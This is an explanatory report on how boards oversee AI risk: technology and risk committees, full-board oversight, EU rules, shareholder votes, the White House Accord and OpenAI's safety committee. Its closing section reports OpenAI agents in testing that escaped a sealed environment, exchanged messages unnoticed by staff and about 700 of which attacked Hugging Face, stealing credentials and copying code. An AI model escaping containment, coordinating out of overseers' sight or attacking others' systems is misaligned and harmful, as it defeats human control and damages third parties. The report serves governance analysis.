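The lender could count its mistakes, but a frontier developer that worries about its model helping someone build a biological weapon has no such record. None of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues studied stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. xAI set a damage threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. No developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

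The same study suggests that measuring risk is a different kind of problem from the missing committees. A developer that copied the best practice among its peers on every point would score 75% for risk governance but only 39% for analyzing and evaluating risk. Companies could already adopt good governance practices from banking or aviation, but the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

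Campos and colleagues answer that a company can describe a harmful event in words and put a number only on its probability. For example, it could set a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts would break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each, using the model's test results where they can. Campos and colleagues compare this approach with aviation, where US regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

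An estimate of AI risk is harder to check than an estimate of aircraft risk. Aircraft fly many millions of hours a year, so investigators can compare estimates with accidents, but an AI developer has much less data. If the true risk of an attack were 10% a year, the company would still have a 59% chance of seeing none in five years. If the risk were 2%, the chance would be 90%. Five years without an attack would therefore give the committee little evidence about which estimate was right. Directors can still use the number to ask experts why they chose it and to notice when it rises, but they should not treat it like the lender's error rate.

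Soft limits are also easy to move. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments between February and August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained the change at length. Some of these revisions may have been sensible, but a risk committee could require managers to bring it every proposed change to a limit, with reasons, before it takes effect, even if nobody can yet measure the underlying risk well.

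## The case for a technology committee

When managers ask directors to loosen a limit on an AI model, someone on the board has to judge whether their reasons are sound. Suppose the consumer lender's managers report that a new credit model predicts repayment with 95% accuracy. If 95% of past borrowers repaid, predicting that everyone would repay would have been just as accurate. A director who has worked with such models would probably raise this at once, but one who hasn't might accept the figure without question.

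The main argument for a technology committee is that directors cannot question what they do not understand, so the board should give oversight of AI to the members who understand it. According to Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026), 66% of directors told the consulting firm McKinsey that their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI. A committee does not solve this by itself. *Do Boards Need a Technology Committee?* (2026), from the consultancy StrategyCorp, argues that a board also needs some directors with technology expertise.

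Supporters also want the same people to weigh AI's benefits and its dangers. Suppose the new model would cut the share of loans the lender wrongly approves from 2% to 1%. If the lender makes 60,000 loans a year and loses $4,000 on each wrong approval, the model would save $2.4 million a year, or $200,000 a month. But it would also make it harder to tell refused applicants why they were refused, as US law requires. Directors who hear only about the legal danger may overlook the savings lost to delay, while those who hear only about the savings may never ask how the lender will explain its refusals.

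*How Boards Can Enhance Technology Oversight to Unlock Potential* (Henderson, Smith and Edgerton) reports on EY's interviews with directors and executives at 18 companies. A director of an electric utility credited its technology committee with helping the company see technology as a source of competitive advantage rather than just infrastructure. At a financial company, three directors met the chief information officer monthly for a one-year trial before the board made the group a formal committee. EY chose companies partly for their reputation as early adopters of new board practices, so companies with worse experiences may be missing from the sample.

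### What these committees cover

According to EY figures published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in August 2026, 17% of S&P 500 boards, or about 85 companies, have a technology committee, up from 15% in 2022 and 10% in 2018. EY's earlier publications gave lower figures, including 7% for 2018 and 13% for 2025, so the difference between 13% and 17% is not evidence of a one-year jump. Technology committees were already slightly more common than risk committees in 2024, according to EY, and only 3% of S&P 500 companies outside finance had a risk committee.

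Most of these committees cover both strategy and risk. In the same 2024 study, 78% of the descriptions of technology committees in proxy statements mentioned technology strategy and 70% mentioned cybersecurity, so at least 48% mentioned both. But 30% did not mention cybersecurity, so a shareholder can't assume that a committee with "technology" in its name oversees technology risk. Only 13%, or eight or nine companies, mentioned AI. That number has almost certainly grown. Henderson and colleagues found that the share of S&P 500 companies listing AI among any committee's duties rose from 6% to 20% in the following year.

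The focus of technology committees varies by industry. In finance, where 22% of S&P 500 companies had a technology committee in 2025, the committees often concentrated on strategy and investment. In health care (19%), they usually dealt with the adoption of new technologies. At information technology companies (20%), they mainly oversaw cybersecurity, probably because the full board handled technology strategy.

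FedEx's *Cyber and technology oversight committee charter*, amended in March 2025, is a good example of the combined approach. The committee discusses with managers how AI and similar technologies "are, or may be, incorporated into the Company's operations, services, and strategies". Under a separate part of the charter, it reviews the risks of the same technologies and what managers are doing about them. It also makes recommendations on projects that need the board's approval.

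The February 2020 versions of *Committee Charters*, from the credit bureau Equifax, required the audit committee to include a financial expert. They did not require any member of the technology committee to know about technology, and only listed experience with technology development, strategy and risk as useful. This is odd given the main argument for having a technology committee.

### How many directors know about AI

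A stricter charter might be hard to satisfy. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) found that only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. By then, 83% of the companies disclosed AI as a risk.

The contrast is a little smaller than it looks, because one figure counts directors and the other counts companies. S&P 500 boards typically have 10 to 12 members, so 2.7% of directors is about 150 of 5,500 seats. If no board had more than one of these directors, 30% of companies would have one. But giving every S&P 500 company a three-member committee of AI experts would take 1,500 experts. Most members of most technology committees will therefore still be learning about AI, with perhaps one who already knows it well.

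Counts of expertise also depend heavily on the definition. In EY's 2026 figures, 5% of S&P 500 directors have AI experience, nearly twice the Conference Board's figure for the year before. For the Fortune 100, *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports EY's finding that 44% of companies mentioned AI expertise among directors' qualifications. 35% said a director had it, and the other 9% said they were looking for it.

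Companies write these descriptions themselves. The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025) warns that lists of directors' skills can reflect a company's priorities as much as the directors' verified abilities. Broader labels are even less informative. Business Chief (2026) cites the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart's finding that 46% of new S&P 500 directors had "technology experience", but notes that the label fits both a retired telecoms chief and a specialist in AI governance. Probably only the specialist would notice the problem with the lender's 95%.

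The most favorable evidence about expertise comes from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research. *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, by Weill, Woerner and Banner, classed 26% of large companies' boards as savvy about AI in 2024. Those companies' return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money) was 10.9 percentage points above their industry average. According to *Three Insights for the Week*, a newsletter from MIT's business school, the study covered 2,788 US companies, and the other 74% averaged 3.8 points below their industries.

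A gap of almost 15 points is too large to attribute mainly to what directors know. Profitable companies can attract sought-after directors more easily, and companies that were already good at technology may be more likely to want them. The definition of digital savvy is also loose. Woerner describes it as an understanding, gained through experience and education, of how emerging technologies will affect business success over the next decade, and a board qualifies if it has a critical mass of directors with that understanding. This looseness may help explain why the MIT researchers found a critical mass on 26% of boards, while ISS, looking at a broader set of companies, found even one director with specialized AI skills at only 16%. High profits also do not show that a board was better at catching a dangerous model.

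### When directors defer to the expert

In *Board Oversight of AI*, a memorandum from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, Gesser, Juergens and colleagues (2026) doubt that most boards need an AI expert. They warn that the other directors may defer to the expert, challenge managers less, and lose their incentive to learn about AI. Candidates from the technology industry may also own shares in AI companies or have business ties to suppliers. An expert with a stake in the lender's AI supplier, for example, would have a conflict of interest when advising the lender on whether to drop that supplier.

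A technology committee could increase deference to the board's expert, because directors outside the committee may assume it has the subject covered, but it could also reduce deference if several members learn enough to disagree with the expert. Few boards have several directors with AI skills. In the five sectors where ISS found most of the AI-skilled directors, only 128 companies had two or more, about a third of those with any. The rest would lose their only specialist if that director retired.

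Knowledge can also go out of date. Some directors who spoke to Henderson and colleagues questioned how long expertise from an executive career lasts. A chief technology officer who retired in 2020 left before companies began using ChatGPT. Institutional investors told EY that appointing a technical expert might not be the best approach and that they cared more about continuing education and access to outside advice. Technology executives worried that a narrow specialist would micromanage them.

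Boards seem to be following the investors' advice. In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, summarized by Morrison, 67% said their boards learned about AI through discussion at regular meetings, 49% through briefings from managers or experts, and 42% from outside advisers. Only 21% planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise, according to The Conference Board. The results so far are modest, with 23% of the executives calling their board highly fluent in AI.

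Supporters of expertise can reasonably reply that directors who know nothing about AI also defer, but to managers. Gesser and colleagues point out that Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on a chief technology officer's report. But the officer may have chosen the project they are reporting on, and an expert director has no such project to defend. Gesser and colleagues say their concerns should not put a company off a well-qualified candidate, though they think AI is fundamental enough to require an expert at very few companies. Equifax could be one of them, because it says it built all its new models and scores in 2025 with its own AI technology.

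### Promoting AI and policing it

Supporters like having one committee consider both the benefits and the dangers of AI, but critics see a conflict of interest. Suppose a technology committee recommends in January that the board spend $20 million on an AI system, and in June the staff find that the system makes serious errors. To warn the full board, the committee's members have to admit that their advice was poor. They may instead persuade themselves that the next update will fix the errors.

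Maximus' *Technology Committee Charter* (2025) assigns one committee both to evaluate the government contractor's major technology investments and to monitor its cybersecurity and compliance risks. FedEx's technology committee also advises the senior data and technology managers, so its members could have to judge a project they helped design.

The reply to this objection is that every board has the same conflict. The full board approves the company's strategy and then monitors whether it is working, and nobody proposes a second board for the monitoring. Splitting the two jobs between committees also has a drawback, because a committee that only polices AI gets no credit when a useful system succeeds and may block too much. The objection rests mainly on inference from members' incentives. EY's published interviews include no example of a technology committee withholding bad news, although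 directors would be unlikely to volunteer one. Studies of data breaches come closer to testing whether these committees reduce harm, but they concern cybersecurity, not AI.

Still, the conflict is easy to reduce. The committee can leave advising managers on individual projects to people who will not later have to judge those projects. The board can also make sure that test results reach someone outside the committee. For example, internal auditors could send their findings on the $20 million system to the audit committee as well as the technology committee, so that the technology committee can't withhold them.

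### Sharing the work with the audit committee

That arrangement gives two committees overlapping duties, which can lead to repeated presentations or, worse, to each committee leaving a problem to the other. Equifax's 2020 charters show one way to divide the work.

| Subject | Technology committee | Audit committee |
|---|---|---|
| Technology strategy, budget and new products | Reviews them and monitors technical and market risks | No specific role |
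| Cybersecurity risk | Oversees it with the audit committee | Oversees it with the technology committee |
| Serious cyber incidents | Reviews causes and repairs, and reports to the board | No specific role |
| Internal audit reports on IT and cybersecurity | Reviews them with the audit committee | Reviews them with the technology committee, and oversees the internal audit staff |
| Legal compliance | No specific role | Oversees it, and may consider how the company's use of data affects civil rights |

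Neither charter mentioned AI. Oversight of an AI credit model would have been split between the two committees, with the technology committee monitoring its development and the audit committee dealing with any unfair refusals of credit. The charters also did not specify which committee should lead on cybersecurity, but they allowed joint meetings. These let everyone hear the same report and question the same managers, but they take up audit committee members' time, which a technology committee is supposed to save.

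FedEx's charter divides the work between committees more clearly. The technology committee reviews the systems that affect internal controls and, where necessary, reports to or consults the audit and finance committee about them. For an AI tool that matches invoices to payments, the technology committee could ask whether the tool works, and the audit and finance committee could assess how any fault affects the accounts.

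Financial companies often have to coordinate three committees. EY found that most of those with a technology committee in 2024 also had a risk committee, but only a few described how the two worked together on cybersecurity. Henderson and colleagues report that some boards keep a regularly updated chart of which committee covers what. Such a chart would be most useful for AI if it listed individual systems, because "AI risk" could belong to any of the three committees.

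A technology committee can also be hard to close. One board in EY's interviews wrote into its committee's mandate that the committee would dissolve after overseeing several large technology projects. An industrial company's board dissolved its technology committee and gave the work to all the directors because technology had become central to the company's strategy and more directors wanted to be involved.

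## The case for the full board, with parts delegated

Supporters of full-board oversight think about AI as that industrial company thought about technology: it matters too much to leave to a few directors.

Suppose a health insurer plans to let AI decide routine claims. The plan would save $30 million a year, eliminate several hundred jobs, get customers faster answers, and lead to lawsuits if the system wrongly refused care. The insurer could spend $8 million of the savings on keeping its most experienced reviewers to check refusals. A finance committee would focus mainly on the $8 million cost, a risk committee on the errors the reviewers would catch, and a compensation committee on the jobs. Only the full board would have to decide whether the checks were worth the money.

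The largest of these decisions would reach the full board anyway, because the board approves strategy. Directors who first hear about the claims system when they vote on buying it are poorly prepared to challenge the plan. When the full board discusses AI regularly, every director also has to learn something about it, so the board depends less on a single expert.

The argument is stronger at companies where AI may be central to strategy. Lopez writes in an August 2026 guide for the insurance broker Gallagher that boards of such companies tend to keep oversight of AI with the full board. Where AI is only an internal productivity tool, the full board has fewer trade-offs to weigh.

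### EU rules for the whole management body

EU law already takes this approach to cybersecurity. Article 20 of the NIS2 Directive requires a company's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation, and the body "can be held liable for infringements". Its members must also take training. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the result as personal accountability for those members.

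The directive works through national laws. According to European Sources Online, it covers medium and large organizations in sectors chosen for their importance to the economy and society, such as energy, transport and health care. Cloud providers, search engines and some other digital businesses based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU if they offer services there, so the rules also apply to some US companies.

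Financial companies have a more detailed rule in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European Union regulation that directly binds banks, insurers, investment firms and others. Under Article 5, the management body must "bear the ultimate responsibility for managing the financial entity's ICT risk", where ICT means information and communication technology. It must set how much of this risk the company will tolerate, approve the technology budget and audit plans, and make sure it hears about major incidents. Some small investment firms, payment companies and pension funds follow simpler rules instead.

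According to the Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top*, directors "cannot passively oversee" under DORA, although they need not all be IT experts. Under either article, a committee can still do the detailed work as long as the full board remains responsible.

The rules are only a partial precedent for AI. A bank that rents a fraud-detection model from a supplier is probably buying an ICT service, so its management body must hear about important changes to the arrangement. But a model that is secure and works as designed, yet refuses loans unfairly, is mostly a matter for other laws. A "management body" may also be broader than a US board, because DORA's definition can include the people "who effectively run the entity". The duty may therefore fall on executives as well as outside directors.

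### When nobody owns the subject

The usual objection to full-board oversight is that when the whole board is responsible for AI risk, no director takes responsibility for it. A committee has a charter that lists its subjects and a chair who must prepare for the meeting. The full board's chair has the whole company to think about, and each director can assume that a colleague has read the test results for the claims model. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) calls who will "own" AI governance a fundamental question for boards.

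Large groups also question managers less efficiently. If a board of 11 spends half an hour on AI and the presentation takes ten minutes, each director has less than two minutes for questions and answers. On a committee of four, each member would have five.

The chief executive usually sits on the full board, and directors may hesitate to ask whether the claims model is failing while the person who championed it is in the room. This is easy to fix, because the outside directors of companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange already have to meet regularly without managers and could discuss AI then.

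Most supporters of full-board oversight would still delegate the details. The full board would set the direction and limits, and each committee would oversee the part of AI closest to its existing work. Lockheed Martin's board divides AI oversight this way. Wenger notes that Lockheed faced no AI-related shareholder proposals in 2025, and suggests that good disclosure and talks with investors may be why. The lack of proposals is weak evidence for the structure, because Wenger counted only nine that season and nearly every company faced none.

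### What investors have asked for

Investors have mostly asked companies to say who oversees AI, without insisting on a particular structure. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey reported by Wenger, 65% of US investors wanted every company to clearly disclose its board's oversight of AI. Glass Lewis' *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* let each company assign this oversight to specific directors, the entire board, a separate committee or a committee with other duties.

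Glass Lewis generally won't base a voting recommendation on how a company oversees AI unless there has been a material incident. Before it opposes any director over a harmful failure, it will identify the directors or committees responsible for AI and examine the board's response and disclosures. *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026), a chart by the law firm Weil, shows that the policy targets individual directors case by case.

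It is not obvious who those individuals would be if the full board had kept oversight of AI. Under the guidelines on environmental and social issues, Glass Lewis may recommend votes against audit committee members if no part of the board has explicit oversight, but the AI policy has no such fallback.

Glass Lewis will stop offering this single set of guidelines in 2027 (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy*). It will instead issue four recommendations for each company, one each for active owners, investors aligned with management, investors focused on governance and investors focused on sustainability (Paul, Weiss, *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*). The same director could therefore receive both favorable and unfavorable recommendations after an AI failure.

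Some shareholders have gone further and asked for a named committee, but they have lost by wide margins. A 2024 proposal at Alphabet, Google's parent company, would have written responsibility for AI into the charter of the audit and compliance committee. The charter already covered privacy, security and human rights, but Trillium's *Alphabet, Inc* (2024) argued that AI was critical enough to need explicit mention. The proposal won 7.4% of the vote, according to PRI, an investor network. Alphabet's two founders hold just over half the votes, so if they opposed it, support among other shareholders was at least 15%.

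Shareholders tried again in June 2026 with a proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, that asked for the audit committee to oversee AI and its risks to human rights. The board had created a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025, which its proxy statement presented as stronger risk oversight, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Excluding the high-vote shares held mostly by the founders, support was an estimated 11.5%, so it had probably fallen among other shareholders. On the same basis, a proposal for a report on the oversight of AI data use won 37.6%, which suggests that shareholders were much more willing to ask for information than to tell the board which committee should oversee AI.

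In 2024, the AFL-CIO, a federation of US labor unions, proposed that Amazon create a committee of independent directors on AI and human rights. Under the proposal, published by PRI, the committee could have hired its own experts and met employees and customers. Investors rejected it that May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Rebuff Studying AI’s Impact on Human Rights* (2024). Amazon's board had opposed all 14 outside proposals on the ballot. In a general reply quoted in GeekWire's *Amazon shareholder proposals on warehouse and union issues lead voting*, the company said some of them contained incorrect assertions or showed a "fundamental lack of understanding of how our business operates".

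A milder proposal followed in 2025, requesting an outside assessment of how well Amazon's board and its committees oversaw AI's risks to human rights. It received 10.27% support, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*. Shareholder proposals of all kinds averaged 27.9% support in 2026, according to the voting-services company Broadridge (cited in Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*).

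These votes are weak evidence of which structure works best. Shareholders could have voted no because they thought the board already had a suitable committee, because they wanted boards to choose their own committees, or because the proposals focused on human rights.

In September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals to a vote. McRitchie (2026), who opposes the change, writes in *Lobby Day* that a final decision could come before the 2027 proxy season. If the rule is rescinded, investors unhappy with a company's AI oversight would depend more on voting against directors, so they would have more reason to find out which directors were responsible.

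### Dividing the work at a health insurer

To see how the compromise might work in detail, suppose the health insurer is a listed US company with audit, risk, technology and compensation committees. One AI model recommends which claims to pay, and a chatbot tells members what their policies cover. AI coding agents, which write and change software, maintain the payment system. The insurer is invented, but in 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued a real one, UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used a faulty algorithm to cut off care for elderly people.

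The full board keeps the decisions that involve trade-offs: how much the claims model may decide without a doctor, what error rate forces a shutdown, and how much of the savings to spend on human review. The committees oversee the rest.

| Risk | Who oversees it | Responsible executive | Regular report | Event that forces immediate escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and the limits on what AI may decide | Full board | Chief executive | Twice a year | A regulator or court restricts the insurer's use of a model |
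| Wrong refusals of claims | Risk committee | Chief medical officer | Quarterly | Doctors overturn more than 6% of a monthly sample of refusals, or a patient suffers serious harm after a wrong refusal |
| Payment errors that affect the accounts | Audit committee | Chief financial officer | Quarterly | An error could change the claims reserves by more than $10 million |
| Chatbot failures and leaks of members' data | Technology committee | Chief information officer | Quarterly | The chatbot shows one member another member's health records |
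| Faulty or insecure code from coding agents | Technology committee | Chief information security officer | Quarterly | An agent changes the live payment system without human approval |
| Job cuts and the loss of experienced reviewers | Compensation committee | Head of human resources | Twice a year | Too few reviewers remain to check refusals on time |

The chief medical officer, rather than the executive who runs the model, answers for wrongly refused claims, because that executive may get credit for the money the model saves. The compensation committee would also have to make sure the medical officer's bonus did not depend on lower claims costs.

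When one of the listed events happens, the responsible executive has 24 hours to tell the chair of the relevant committee and the chair of the board. NIS2 gives companies the same time to send the authorities an early warning of a significant cyber incident. The insurer may not be subject to NIS2, but 24 hours is still a suitable deadline. Directors should also hear about an incident before the public does, and the SEC requires a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

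Immediate escalation matters because many patients could be wrongly refused before the next quarterly meeting. Suppose the insurer refuses 20,000 claims a month on the model's advice, and doctors normally find 3% of these refusals wrong, or 600. A bad update raises the rate to 9%, or 1,800. If the committee heard only at its next quarterly meeting, the update could cause up to 3,600 extra wrong refusals by then. If doctors rechecked 400 refusals a month, as the lender's loan officers recheck approvals, the error rate they found would almost certainly exceed the 6% limit after the first month, when the update had caused about 1,200 extra wrong refusals.

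The same update shows why the full board has to review the delegated parts together. If the average refused claim is worth $1,500, those 1,200 extra refusals would appear in the insurer's monthly results as a saving of $1.8 million. The chief financial officer might report falling claims costs to one committee while the chief medical officer reported rising errors to another. Directors should see savings, wrong refusals, staffing and lawsuits side by side at the full board's twice-yearly session. Committee chairs should also report at every board meeting in between.

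Lopez suggests that a board test its structure by checking whether it can explain where oversight sits, how information reaches directors, who in management is responsible for AI, and how risks are escalated. The insurer's table covers all four points, but six reporting lines take a lot of work to maintain. A company that uses AI mainly to draft emails could probably manage with one committee and an annual discussion by the full board.

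### A risk between two charters

The insurer's table still has a gap. Suppose a member asks the chatbot whether her policy covers a heart scan, and it wrongly tells her that it doesn't. She goes without the scan and never files a claim.

The risk committee's charter covers wrongly refused claims, but the doctors' monthly sample can't include a claim that nobody filed. The technology committee's charter covers the security, availability and performance of digital services, and its reports show that the chatbot was online, leaked nothing and answered in two seconds. Both committees could fulfill their charters and never hear about a member who didn't file a claim because the chatbot wrongly told her she wasn't covered. If the chatbot answers 50,000 coverage questions a month and makes this mistake in 1% of them, it misleads 500 members.

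| Document | Original clause | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk committee charter | The committee oversees the risk that the company wrongly refuses a claim. | The committee oversees the risk that an employee, supplier or AI system wrongly refuses, delays or discourages care that a policy covers, whether or not the member files a claim. |
| Technology committee charter | The committee oversees the security, availability and performance of digital services. | The committee oversees the security, availability and performance of digital services. It makes sure that the risk committee receives monthly tests of what those services tell members about their coverage. |
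| Board's governance guidelines | None | The full board oversees any AI risk that no charter clearly assigns, until it gives the risk to a named committee. |

The first redrafted clause defines the risk by the harm to the member instead of by the company's paperwork, and makes one committee responsible for it. The second gives that committee the information it needs. Staff could produce this information by asking the chatbot several hundred questions with known answers every month. The chief medical officer would report the results, and a wrong answer about emergency care would trigger the 24-hour rule.

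The third clause covers systems the insurer has not bought yet. It could also become an excuse to leave difficult subjects with the full board indefinitely, so the board should assign each new risk by its next meeting.

Sharing a subject between committees does not by itself make directors liable. A Delaware court dismissed an oversight claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds, where two committees had shared responsibility for cybersecurity. The gap is still worth closing because the member needs her scan. The company's lawyers can look for other gaps by listing the people each AI system could harm and checking which committee's regular report would reveal that harm.

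## The case for an independent safety committee at AI developers

The insurer could list the people its chatbot might mislead, because they were its own members, but a frontier developer can't list everyone its model might harm. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may never have heard of the developer, and they have no contract with it and no vote for its directors.

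People who want AI developers to have an independent safety committee worry that a developer can gain from releasing a model too early because outsiders would bear most of the damage. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $100 million a week, and its testers see a 1% chance that the model will help someone cause $100 billion of damage. Four more weeks of work would cost the company $400 million, but would cut the chance to 0.1% and so prevent an expected $900 million of damage. If the company could pay no more than $10 billion in compensation before going bankrupt, its own expected saving would be only $90 million, so its finances would favor releasing the model now. Nobody can estimate such chances well, but in this example outsiders would bear nine-tenths of the damage whatever the chance was.

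Executives often have further reasons to hurry. They own shares, they may have promised investors a launch date, and they can see what rivals are about to release. Supporters therefore want non-executive directors to make the final decision. They also want those directors to be able to stop a release, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

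Removing the executives solves only part of the problem. The independent directors of an ordinary company still answer to its shareholders, who would also gain from the early release. A committee meant to protect outsiders probably needs a different legal duty as well as different members.

Critics reply that stopping one company does little if a rival releases a similar model a month later, and that delay hurts people who would have benefited from the model. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, partly agrees about rivals. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. But he thinks a single developer can do a lot by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the dangers.

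### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, are not on the list.

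The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of controls and audits. The first is controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should also keep models from breaking into other people's systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds. The third is an outside auditor or evaluator that tests the controls independently. The fourth is an independent board committee that oversees the people running the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and outside auditors, and makes sure the problems are fixed.

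Listed companies already check their accounts in much the same way, with managers, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The law defines independence for audit committee members and the outside auditor, but as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who may audit an AI developer, what independence requires of them or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls and then judge whether they work. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so stricter rules might bring it business, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

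The reported terms also give the committee no power to stop a release while staff fix a problem. They don't seem to require a new committee either, so a company could presumably give the role to its audit committee, as long as the members were independent and handled the extra reports.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, 2026, the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

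| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance |

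The wording on the committee is the weakest of the five. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits each company only to "aim to" have the committee meet. The meeting may also come too early to be very useful. An auditor hired on December 31 would have one month to work before it, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the meeting, so directors could be reviewing compliance with rules that managers had finished writing only that day.

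A company that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

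### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Two years before the signing, OpenAI had a committee like this with more power than the accord calls for. Altman, the chief executive, was a member at first but stepped down in 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since that year. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that it had four members in November 2025, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. With Christiano it should now have five, if nobody has left.

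A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which develops and sells OpenAI's models. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so it is outside the company whose releases it can stop.

This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured to raise money more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan in court, and they obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to. Delaware's attorney general had a say because she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits formed in the state. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). People a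 model might harm therefore have a legal representative, which they lack at an ordinary company.

Under the terms, the committee must remain part of the Foundation, and it oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. Managers therefore can't overcome the committee's objection just by showing that they followed their policy. The chair cannot be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of its board and committees and must receive the same information as its directors.

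Another term requires the company's directors to decide safety and security issues based only on OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. In the example of the $100 million model, they would have to ignore the $400 million cost of waiting, at least as a loss to shareholders.

The Foundation also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can remove them too, but so can shareholders with two-thirds of the vote, who may dismiss no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, warns that shareholders could use this power against directors they thought cared too much about the mission.

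The committee also faces some financial pressure. The Foundation received a 26% stake in the company, and by September 2026 that stake was worth close to $200 billion. If stopping a release reduced the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper. The Foundation also has the right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the coalition fears that this could bias the committee's decisions on releases. Although the money is meant for charity, a director could sincerely believe that $2 billion for medical research justified a small extra risk.

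### How the committee has used its power

For a long time nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever delayed a model. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in 2025, saying its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" twice. He said that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

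This is the best available evidence that such a committee can slow down a commercial developer, but it is limited because Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two month-long delays over a dangerous capability would be much stronger evidence than two day-long delays over a missing report. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, since managers may respect the committee or may never have faced a request they had much reason to resist.

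OpenAI's history also shows why formal power may not be enough. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within five days after most of the employees threatened to leave. Stopping one release is a much smaller step than dismissing the chief executive, so the committee's power may be easier to use. But the committee has not had to use it, at least in public, against determined opposition from managers, staff and investors.

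### An attack that came before any release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models caused serious harm to another company while they were still in testing. The coalition's second report, Not For Private Gain (2026), describes what happened. In May, models in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. OpenAI staff noticed agents on separate tasks exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and restarted the tests three days later.

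The agents then escaped again. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI did not realize for about a week that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

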